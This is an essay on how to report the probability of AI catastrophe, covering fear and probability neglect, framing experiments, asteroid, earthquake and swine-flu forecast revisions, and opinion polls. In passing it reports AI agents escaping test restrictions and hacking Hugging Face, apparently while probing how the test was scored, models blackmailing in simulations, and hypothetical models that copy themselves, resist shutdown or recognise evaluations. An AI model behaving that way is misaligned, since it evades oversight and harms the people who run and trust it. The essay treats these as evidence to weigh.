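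A memo writer should also check how old the evidence is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers research published before December 2025 and says that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April 2026, agents were completing three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate.

### A model paragraph

The paragraph below gives the probability, the loss, the main doubt, the cost of acting and what would change the advice. The measure and its cost are invented.

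> We recommend that independent evaluators test whether the most capable AI models can evade human oversight before developers release them. The median expert on a 2026 panel gave a 2% chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That would be over 800 million people, so the expected loss is at least 16 million lives. We are least sure of the 2%, which is a judgement with no past cases behind it and could be ten times too high or too low. The tests would cost about $5 billion by 2050, including delays to useful products. If saving a life is worth $10 million, the tests are worth their cost if they remove at least one part in 32,000 of the risk, or one part in 3,200 if the true chance is only 0.2%. We think they are likely to remove that much, but we cannot prove it. We would advise ending the tests if evaluators could no longer stop models from recognising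 them, and strictly limiting use if a model outside a laboratory copied itself and resisted being shut down.

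## Choosing the tone, the examples and the other risks to mention

A minister who reads that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% may forget the figure if the next page describes mass graves. Fear can make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and lose track of how likely it is. A writer who chooses every number carefully can therefore still mislead readers with the tone, an anecdote or a photograph.

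### How fear crowds out probability

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that might end badly for them, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median payments depended on the kind of harm:

| Possible harm | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
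| A short, painful but not dangerous electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The second chance is 99 times the first. People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the more likely loss of money, but less than 1.5 times as much to avoid the more likely shock. In a later experiment on the same idea, the price people wanted for accepting a shock didn't vary between a 1% chance and certainty.

Rottenstreich and Hsee also found a similar effect with prizes. People preferred cash to a kiss from their favourite film star when they were sure to get what they chose, but preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was small. However, *Many Labs 2*, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, found a tiny effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications. This failure to replicate concerns the prizes, not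 the shocks, but it is a reason not to treat the theory as settled. People can also easily imagine the pain of a shock, while human extinction may be too remote to have the same effect.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this pattern probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when people feel strong emotion, they focus on the outcome and give too little thought to its likelihood. Large differences in probability often still matter to them, but less than they should.

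Even without strong emotion, people tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". Sunstein cites insurance research in which people would pay almost nothing to cover risks below some threshold, and far more than the expected loss to cover risks above it. A 2% chance of catastrophe could end up in either category, and an article's tone may affect which. Stressing how small the chance is may not calm readers. In other studies Sunstein cites, people became more worried after discussing a tiny risk, even when most of what they heard was trustworthy reassurance.

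Sunstein concludes from this that a government that wants people to take a real danger more seriously should describe the worst case instead of quoting statistics, and that one that wants to calm them may do better to change the subject. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he adds that a vivid worst case can stop people from ignoring a danger. This may be good advice for changing behaviour, but a reporter who followed it would leave out the number that readers most need.

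Sunstein's account has limits that matter for AI. He accepts that when nobody can assign a probability, people might do well to concentrate on the worst case. A reader who distrusts every estimate of AI risk therefore isn't necessarily wrong to think mainly about the outcome. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) object to Sunstein's wish to give experts more authority over risk, because people's fears partly express their values. Someone may dread losing control to machines more than dying in an epidemic, even if the odds and the number of deaths are the same. A writer can correct such a reader's idea of the odds without telling her which outcome she should fear more.

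### What frightening and hopeful texts change

An Oxford master's student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophes. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised ratings of existential risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers also found it less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

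All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article produced the highest average support, but the differences between the articles weren't significant. Readers' belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than their fear. The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more inclined to look for information or start a conversation about the risks.

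There was only one article for each tone, so something other than the emotion could explain the differences. The student also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. And if more people call a risk "extremely high", we can't tell whether they are now nearer the truth, because the phrase has no fixed meaning.

In Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, the main question was whether it matters if a text describes AI in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks". It made little or no difference to the opinions of the 718 Americans who read otherwise neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages, with excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article on Hinton's warnings and a report on AI models that resorted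 to blackmail in simulations. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The averages on five-point scales changed as follows:

| What people rated | Change after the "Doomsday" packet | Change after the four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

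The evidence for the change in the first row is very strong. Hou and colleagues calculated that the answers were about 147,000 times as likely if the packet had an effect as if it had none. The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

People in every group agreed less with statements about human control of AI after reading, probably because the statements had changed. Before reading, they judged fairly mild ones, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell least among those who had read the "Doomsday" packet's warnings about uncontrollable AI, so the packet may have increased their worry about control, although Hou and colleagues didn't test this comparison. The result on AI's effect on society is easier to trust because that question was the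 same both times.

Most of the packet was about what AI might do, but it changed what people thought of AI's effect on society in general. A writer who reports a 2% chance of catastrophe may likewise lower readers' opinion of AI as a whole without helping them understand the 2%.

The event at Harvard in March 2026 is an example of persuasion in person. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. A longer conversation followed, in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Soares and Kestin also wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped to assess the effect of his own talk.

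About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across the surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People had chosen from seven broad ranges, so this was a move of only one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

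Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine raised theirs and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5. Some people may have given higher answers because they felt the occasion called for it, and the matched group excludes anyone who left before the second survey.

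A message that raises estimates would move someone who began at zero closer to the researchers' median, but it would move the typical participant in the AI Impacts argument experiment, who began at 11%, further from it. None of the experiments in this section measured whether people knew what estimates specialists give, so none can show that a message left its audience better informed.

### Vivid stories

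*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis, with 1,794 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant read one short story about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

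Every story increased concern, but those with a single victim increased it by only 0.06 points more than the others. The difference was statistically significant and seemed to arise because people found single-victim stories more vivid, but it was too small to justify choosing an unrepresentative victim over a good statistic.

Most of the stories were about harms that had already happened, but the most compelling one was about an imagined victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, which suggests that stories about the future can work too. But a nerve agent that kills one person is very different from a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions. A reader who commented on the study doubted that the finding would apply to AI takeover, where specific scenarios seemed to backfire. Ward's team worried that a story can be too vivid, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have been for nuclear power.

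Specific scenarios have a logical problem as well. A story becomes less probable with every uncertain detail a writer adds, because all the details have to be true together. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, one catastrophe in ten would involve an engineered virus, and in one in five of those cases somebody would release it at an airport. The chance of a catastrophe that begins with a virus at an airport is

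0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004

or 1 in 2,500. But readers can picture the airport, so they may come away thinking that a catastrophe is more likely than they did before. Psychologists call the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it the conjunction fallacy. A writer who uses such a scene should add that it is one of many possible routes to disaster, and that the 2% covers all of them.

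### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think stories about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued similarly in *Scientific American*, calling for policy based on sound research instead of industry hype.

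*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people, most of them American and some British. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. Then they rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also judged how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

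The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on concern about present harms were mixed:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
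| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, only the 0.18 effect was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, which critics of extinction stories would expect, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment rated AI as more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

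*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* presents the result as evidence that people who become more worried about one danger from AI don't become less worried about others. It also quotes a post in which Hoes dismissed existential risks as "sci-fi doom", so she is unlikely to have been trying to help those who warn of extinction. The rise of 0.18 suggests that worries can reinforce each other, although the third experiment didn't confirm this.

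The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading some headlines. Space on a front page, research funding and parliamentary time are limited, though a person's capacity for worry may not be. If a legislature devotes its one AI bill of the year to extinction, it may well neglect deepfakes, whatever voters think. The experiments don't refute critics who fear this kind of distraction, but those critics would need evidence of what editors and governments dropped.

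### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the risk of extinction seriously, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they recommend that campaigns talk mostly about jobs, children and relationships, hoping that worry about these will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

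An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last overall. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

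This method ranks messages against one another, so existential risk could come last even if its messages persuaded many people. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't observe anyone doing either. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single odd one about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they measured success by mobilisation, not by what people learned.

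They discuss an awkward counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear war even though its subject was mass death. They attribute this to the world having seen Hiroshima and to many viewers remembering the Second World War. That may be right, but it also suggests people can engage with an enormous danger once they have seen something like it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports this idea. In focus groups in July and August 2026, the research firm had conservative and liberal men and women turn dials to show their reactions as they listened to messages. The most successful script began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to emerging problems, and ended with catastrophe and proposed laws.

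In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents, which had escaped the restrictions of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering.

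Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or say who paid for the research. It didn't try the topics in a different order, so we can't tell whether moving from present to future harms helped. Most of the effect may have come from the Hugging Face story.

The best argument for beginning with present harms is that readers already know something about them and can judge whether the writer is being fair. Some present harms are also evidence about future ones. Policies for present and future harms may overlap too, since Engagious found that people supported its six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

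The objection is that the writer may end up making a different claim. AI could put millions of people out of work without causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe could happen while unemployment was low. A reader who supports a law on AI because of jobs hasn't learned anything about the chance of catastrophe, and may want retraining instead of safety tests. If employment then holds up, she loses her reason to support the law even though the catastrophic risk hasn't changed.

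Familiar examples can also distort readers' sense of the risks they illustrate. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the much-reported suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. They still consider vivid stories of present harms useful "regardless of how common they may be". Reporters shouldn't accept that distortion for the sake of a vivid story, though campaigners might.

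A present harm is worth citing alongside a claim about catastrophe if the claim would be weaker had the harm never happened. A deepfake scam usually makes no difference to the claim, so it belongs in a separate article or a clearly separate part of the same one. The Hugging Face incident does bear on a disputed step, whether AI systems can get around human controls, but it doesn't show that they would use that ability to kill people. METR, which investigated the incident in August, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

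Warnings about AI also often mention pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites polls in which 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with this wording. Respondents could agree with it without thinking that the three dangers are equally likely or severe. A writer who compares AI to nuclear war should say whether the comparison is about priority, likelihood or severity. Otherwise, readers may come to dread AI as they dread nuclear war, without any evidence.

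### Headline, image, opening and closing

Hoes and Gilardi changed some of their participants' answers by showing them only headlines and short introductions, which are all that many people read of a real article. The usual mistake is to put the disaster in the headline ("AI could wipe out humanity, scientists warn") and its probability near the end. "Typical expert sees 1 in 50 chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050" is longer but much more informative. If the article is about a failed safety test, the headline should be about the test.

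None of these experiments tested pictures, but Sunstein thinks that much depends on whether people can visualise the worst case, and a photograph of a ruined city shows it to them. A picture of a robot with red eyes suggests a cause that few of the experts have in mind, and one of a smiling robot shaking a child's hand is no more accurate. An editor could instead use a chart with a dot for each expert's estimate, or a photograph of the people or the laboratory in the story.

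Writers often open with the most moving example they can find, even if it has little to do with the claim. An article about loss of control that begins with a worker replaced by a chatbot will make readers think about jobs. A real incident relevant to loss of control is better, provided the next sentences explain how far it was from a catastrophe. If the only suitable example is imaginary, the writer should say so before describing it, because a reader who has already pictured the scene may not take in a later correction.

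Writers often end with the most frightening or most soothing quotation, which leaves readers with a mood instead of an estimate. A hopeful ending such as "There is still time to prevent this" is a factual claim, so the writer needs evidence that the proposed measures would work. A better ending gives readers something to watch for, such as how fast AI improves up to 2030, because the expert panel's forecasts depend heavily on that.

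## Revising a warning in public as the evidence changes

A writer who tells readers what to watch for should report back when it happens. By then the estimate may have risen, fallen or become outdated, and readers may take any change as proof that the first warning was wrong. Officials faced this problem over an asteroid in 2025, an earthquake in 2009 and an influenza virus in 1976, with very different results.

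### An asteroid that reached 3%

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide. Astronomers soon worked out that it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032, with severe damage to the area around the impact. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, follows the estimate up to its peak, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the figures for the fall:

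| Date | Estimated chance of impact |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | about 0.5% |
| 27 January | 1% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

Astronomers learned more about the asteroid's path during those two months, but the path itself didn't change. Suppose their measurements show that in 2032 the asteroid will be somewhere on a line 1.3 million km long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide and lies on the line, so the chance of a collision is 1%. Better measurements shorten the line to 430,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. The next measurements shorten the line again, and the Earth is no longer on it, so the chance drops to zero. If the asteroid had been heading for us, the chance would have kept rising towards 100%.

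The timing of the fall also had a simple cause. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in observations from 9 to 15 February, when the full moon made the sky too bright. By the time the sky was dark enough again, the asteroid had faded, and only larger telescopes could measure it well. Observations from those telescopes ruled out the impact.

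ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this rise and fall a "well understood pattern", which doesn't mean it is common. If a forecaster's 1% is sound, her estimate has at most a one-in-three chance of later reaching 3%, because otherwise her later estimates would average more than 1%. According to Live Science's *'Potentially hazardous' asteroid 2024 YR4 was Earth's first real-life planetary defense test* (2025), the impact odds of 99.9% of newly found asteroids don't climb for a month like this.

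Two weeks before the estimated probability of impact peaked, the NASA orbit specialist Farnocchia showed other astronomers simulations of how it might change (*Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, 2025). It would probably drop below 0.1%, but could exceed 20% in the worst case. He also estimated that asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so a 1% alert should come about once in 50 years. At that rate, 99 out of 100 such alerts should end in a miss.

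### How the agencies presented it

NASA said little at first, to avoid overdramatising a probability that would most likely fall, and published its first post on 29 January. The European Space Agency released more information somewhat earlier, and advised its partners to avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of no impact. That is true, but it has the same drawback as "a 98% chance of avoiding disaster". NASA described 2.3% as an "extremely low possibility", an odd phrase for one of the highest probabilities it had ever recorded for an object that large. But in the same update it explained that new observations might rule out an impact, as they had for many earlier asteroids, or might raise the probability. Readers who saw this had no reason to think NASA was backing down in embarrassment when the probability later fell sharply.

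Both agencies used the Torino scale, which combines the likelihood of a collision and the damage it would do into a single number from 0 to 10. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction. According to NASA's published definition of level 3, new observations will "most likely" return the object to level 0, but the public should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away, as this one was.

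Astronomers had learned to write it this way from earlier scares. According to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, the public used to see NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day. The original scale described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern", and critics complained that it frightened people. MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* reported in 2005 that astronomers had changed this to "meriting attention by astronomers" and put more emphasis on the fact that the rating would probably return to 0. Twenty years later, Live Science still labelled level 3 "Concerning".

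On 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent its *Final Notification* (2025), with the 0.004% figure in the title, to the same UN office and space agencies it had alerted in January. NASA also sent the news to the American officials it had originally warned. Borzych considers the public messaging a success, although journalists kept asking why the number changed and one newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites to add countries that weren't on the original. But he was reviewing the work of the agency that hosted him, and he examined press coverage rather than readers' understanding.

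There was still a 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. That estimate had also risen over several months, from 0.8%, before new observations ruled out an impact. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) announced this a year after most people had stopped following the story.

### Reassurance before an earthquake

In early 2009 small tremors kept shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila, and many residents slept outside. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, made headlines by predicting a large earthquake from radon levels. Lucibella reported for the American Physical Society that seismologists say this method has no scientific basis. On 31 March a national commission of experts on major risks held a special meeting about the tremors.

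The scientists judged that a major earthquake was "unlikely but cannot be ruled out". According to Joffe's *The L'Aquila Quake Decision and the Stigma Against Science* (2013), this reached the public as "no danger". Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people, according to a 2013 address by the seismologist Thomas Jordan, *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*.

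The officials were right that Giuliani couldn't predict earthquakes, but that didn't mean the city was safe. Jordan has pointed out that the probability of a large earthquake can change by a factor of 100 or more over time. Suppose it is normally 1 in 100,000 in a given week and a series of tremors raises it to 1 in 1,000. "Unlikely" is accurate before and after the tremors, so a resident who hears only that word doesn't learn that her risk has gone up a hundredfold. If she knew, she might reasonably decide to sleep in her car for a few nights, even with a 99.9% chance that there will be no large earthquake that week.

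Journalists can make the same mistake when they debunk a bad prediction about AI. A journalist who shows that a claim of extinction by 2030 rests on a misquotation has removed one reason to worry, and should then report the remaining estimates. The earthquake did not vindicate Giuliani, either. Radon levels rise so often without an earthquake that one apparent success is weak evidence for his method.

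In October 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, to six years in prison for manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake. Prosecutors argued that reassuring statements by De Bernardinis, then deputy head of the civil protection department, had persuaded residents to sleep indoors, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. People often remember the case instead as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The judges found a proven link between an expert's words and some victims' actions only in his case, according to The Scientist. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila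 earthquake case* (2015). Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the appeal verdict seemed to her "an appropriate criminal outcome".

After the earthquake, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting (2009) distinguished a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or won't happen, from a forecast, which gives a probability between zero and one. Both "no danger" and Giuliani's warning were predictions. The commission recommended that authorities decide openly and in advance what they will do when the probability passes certain thresholds. Jordan and other seismologists have since argued that people deserve this information, and that officials who withhold it for fear of panic underestimate the public.

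### A vaccination campaign with no stopping point

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the virus resembled the strain scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

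The World Health Organization chose to wait and see. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, found that this was mainly because its member states could produce so little vaccine. So although the decision looks wise in hindsight, it isn't good evidence that the Americans had misjudged the danger.

They did handle the following months badly. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), who studied the campaign at the health secretary's request, explain in their chapter *Starting and Stopping* that manufacturers and insurers refused to let anyone use the vaccine before 1 October. A pandemic could have appeared in the roughly six months before then, but none did.

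Some invented numbers show how much this should have mattered. Suppose that in March officials put the chance of a pandemic at 10%. A pandemic virus would have an 80% chance of spreading noticeably by October, and a harmless one would have a 5% chance of seeming to. If no spread appears, the chance of a pandemic falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%

Vaccinating everyone might still be right at 2.3%, but officials would have to work that out again. By October, they could also keep the finished vaccine in storage until a second outbreak.

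Instead, the response to a possible pandemic had become a fixed programme. About 40 million people got the vaccine before the campaign stopped on 16 December, after some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. No pandemic came, and public health officials lost credibility, according to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg.

In 1977 government auditors recommended that when the health department has to act on very limited data, it should set points for formally re-evaluating the programme. David Sencer, who had led the federal disease-control agency during the campaign, replied that his side had done this, though not formally. Neustadt and Fineberg thought he was partly right. But formality matters because people who have spent months defending a programme can usually find a reason to continue it. They'll find that harder if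 they wrote down in March which results in September would make them stop.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Many officials worry that people will ignore a warning if earlier ones turned out to be false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with 354 participants who had to keep a town's roads safe over a series of winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, then decided whether to pay for salt or risk ice. Some groups got more false alarms than others, with the computer recommending salt on nights when the roads didn't freeze.

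People who experienced more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was statistically significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Making false alarms slightly rarer had no clear benefit, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led participants to follow the advice more and make better decisions.

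*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a similar game in which players decided whether to sound a siren. Probabilities were better than flat recommendations at persuading players to sound it, because false certainty made the recommendations more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Giving both kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how risk figures lead to a recommendation didn't seem to be an adequate substitute for giving the figures.

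Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In a survey of Americans in tornado-prone areas, Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with a higher rate of false alarms were less likely to protect themselves after a warning. But people's impressions of the false-alarm rate didn't match the actual rate, so it isn't clear that they were reacting to remembered false alarms.

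The benefit of giving a probability probably carries over from these games to AI warnings, even though players learn the outcome within minutes and lose only points, while readers may wait decades and hear dozens of warnings in the meantime. A newspaper that reports "AI will kill us by 2030" is wrong if we are alive in 2031. But if it reports ten unrelated dangers at 2% each, there is an 82% chance that none will happen (0.98^10), and a reader who knew the figures has no reason to feel cheated when none does.

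### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

At the peak, three centres independently calculated the asteroid's chance of impact from the same measurements and a well-tested theory of gravity, and got 2.3%, 2.8% and 3.1%. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction by AI differed by a factor of eight, and neither group had anything like an orbit to calculate from. A change in an AI estimate may therefore reflect a different group of respondents or a change of mood rather than new evidence.

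An asteroid's estimated chance of impact can rise and then drop to almost zero as astronomers measure its position more precisely. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe aren't based on measurements like these, so if experts' median estimate rises from 2% to 4%, a reporter can't reassure readers that such numbers usually return to zero.

Richard Binzel, who created the Torino scale, told IFLScience that nature had already settled whether the asteroid would hit, adding, "We just don't know that answer yet." Whether AI causes a catastrophe, however, depends partly on what people do, including how they respond to warnings. If developers adopt better safeguards and no catastrophe follows, the warning may have been a false alarm or may have prevented the disaster. Forecasters can abuse this ambiguity, since anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked. They are more believable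 if they said beforehand which safeguards would lower their estimate.

Years without a disaster are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose we think it equally likely that the yearly risk is 5% or 0.1%. After five safe years, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to

0.95^5 / (0.95^5 + 0.999^5) = 44%

Now suppose that AI can't cause a catastrophe until it reaches some capability it doesn't yet have. Five safe years before that point are certain under both theories, so the probability stays at 50%. Safe years after that point would lower it. A sceptic who cites a safe decade should therefore say which dangerous abilities AI systems had during it, and a worried forecaster should say which abilities AI would need to have before safe years would lower the estimate.

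An estimate with a fixed deadline should also fall as the deadline approaches, even without new evidence. At a constant yearly rate, the panel's estimate of 2% by 2050 would fall to about 1.2% by the end of 2036, because ten of the 24 years would have passed. The headline "Experts grow calmer about AI" would be wrong, because the yearly risk would not have changed.

Some people dismiss AI warnings because every earlier prediction of the end of the world has been false. In *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, D'Abramo (2010) makes a more careful version of this argument about asteroids. He divides the number of asteroids that hit the Earth by the number that appear on official risk lists. For an asteroid about 300 metres wide, the result is less than one in a million. In 2004, astronomers estimated a 1 in 38 chance that Apophis, an asteroid of roughly that size, would hit the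 Earth. Later observations ruled out that impact.

D'Abramo's ratio is flawed because it leaves out the probability calculated for the particular asteroid. Astronomers add hundreds of objects to the lists each year, and the very few that ever reach 1% aren't typical. Past doomsday predictions are a similarly mixed group. They are a good reason to ask what evidence supports a new one, but a failed prophecy based on scripture is weak evidence about a forecast based on the abilities of AI systems.

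### A procedure for revisions

These steps draw on all three cases. Nobody seems to have tested them on coverage of AI.

1. Record the date, the exact event, the deadline, the forecaster and the assumptions. Keep the old figure visible when a new one replaces it.
2. Name in advance the evidence that would move the figure, in which direction and by roughly how much.
3. Choose a time to look again, such as the next wave of an expert panel. A weekly series, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO, will produce many small movements that don't deserve an article. If the warning supports a policy, set a point at which the policy stops unless someone makes the case for it again.
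4. Explain each change. New evidence, a reworded question, different respondents and a nearer deadline can all move a number.
5. Report falls as prominently as rises. If the rise was on the front page or went out to every subscriber, the fall should too.
6. Don't call a low-probability forecast a failure just because the event didn't happen.

The second step allows a useful check, because a forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average out to her present estimate. Suppose she now says 2%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that evaluators will find a model that copies itself and resists being shut down, and says that this would raise her estimate to 8%. Then if they don't find one, she has to go down to 1.33%:

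0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1.33% = 2%

A forecaster is inconsistent if she would raise her estimate after bad news but would never lower it if the bad news didn't come. A reporter can check for this by asking, "What would make you more worried?" and "If that hasn't happened by 2030, what will your estimate be?"

A year without a catastrophe counts heavily against a forecaster who put the chance at 90%, because such a year is about ten times as likely if the true chance was 1% than if it was 90%. A forecaster who said 2% may also have reasoned badly, but critics have to show that from the reasoning itself or from how the forecaster's other estimates turned out.

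A published revision need not be long. In this example, all the figures and findings for 2028 are invented:

> Updated June 2028: The median expert on the panel now gives a 1.5% chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, down from 2% in June 2026. About a third of the fall is because two fewer years remain. Experts who lowered their estimates further mostly cited tests in which new models stopped resisting shutdown. We said in 2026 that such a result would be a reason for less concern. The estimate is still a judgement, and it could rise again.

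## Testing whether readers end up better informed

A newspaper can choose its words carefully, correct its figures on time and still leave readers with the wrong idea. The only way to find out what they understood is to ask them. Pollsters already ask the public about AI and extinction, but their questions measure several different things and don't show whether people know what specialists think.

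### What Americans tell pollsters

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely various predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future", and 53% called "AI will destroy humanity" very or somewhat likely. Eleven months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The first poll asked about likelihood and the second about concern, so it would be a mistake to report the 20-point difference as a rise in belief in an AI apocalypse.

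Surveys that word the question differently get different answers. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought extinction by AI likely. YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI makes people feel more concerned or more excited.

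| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity"? | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
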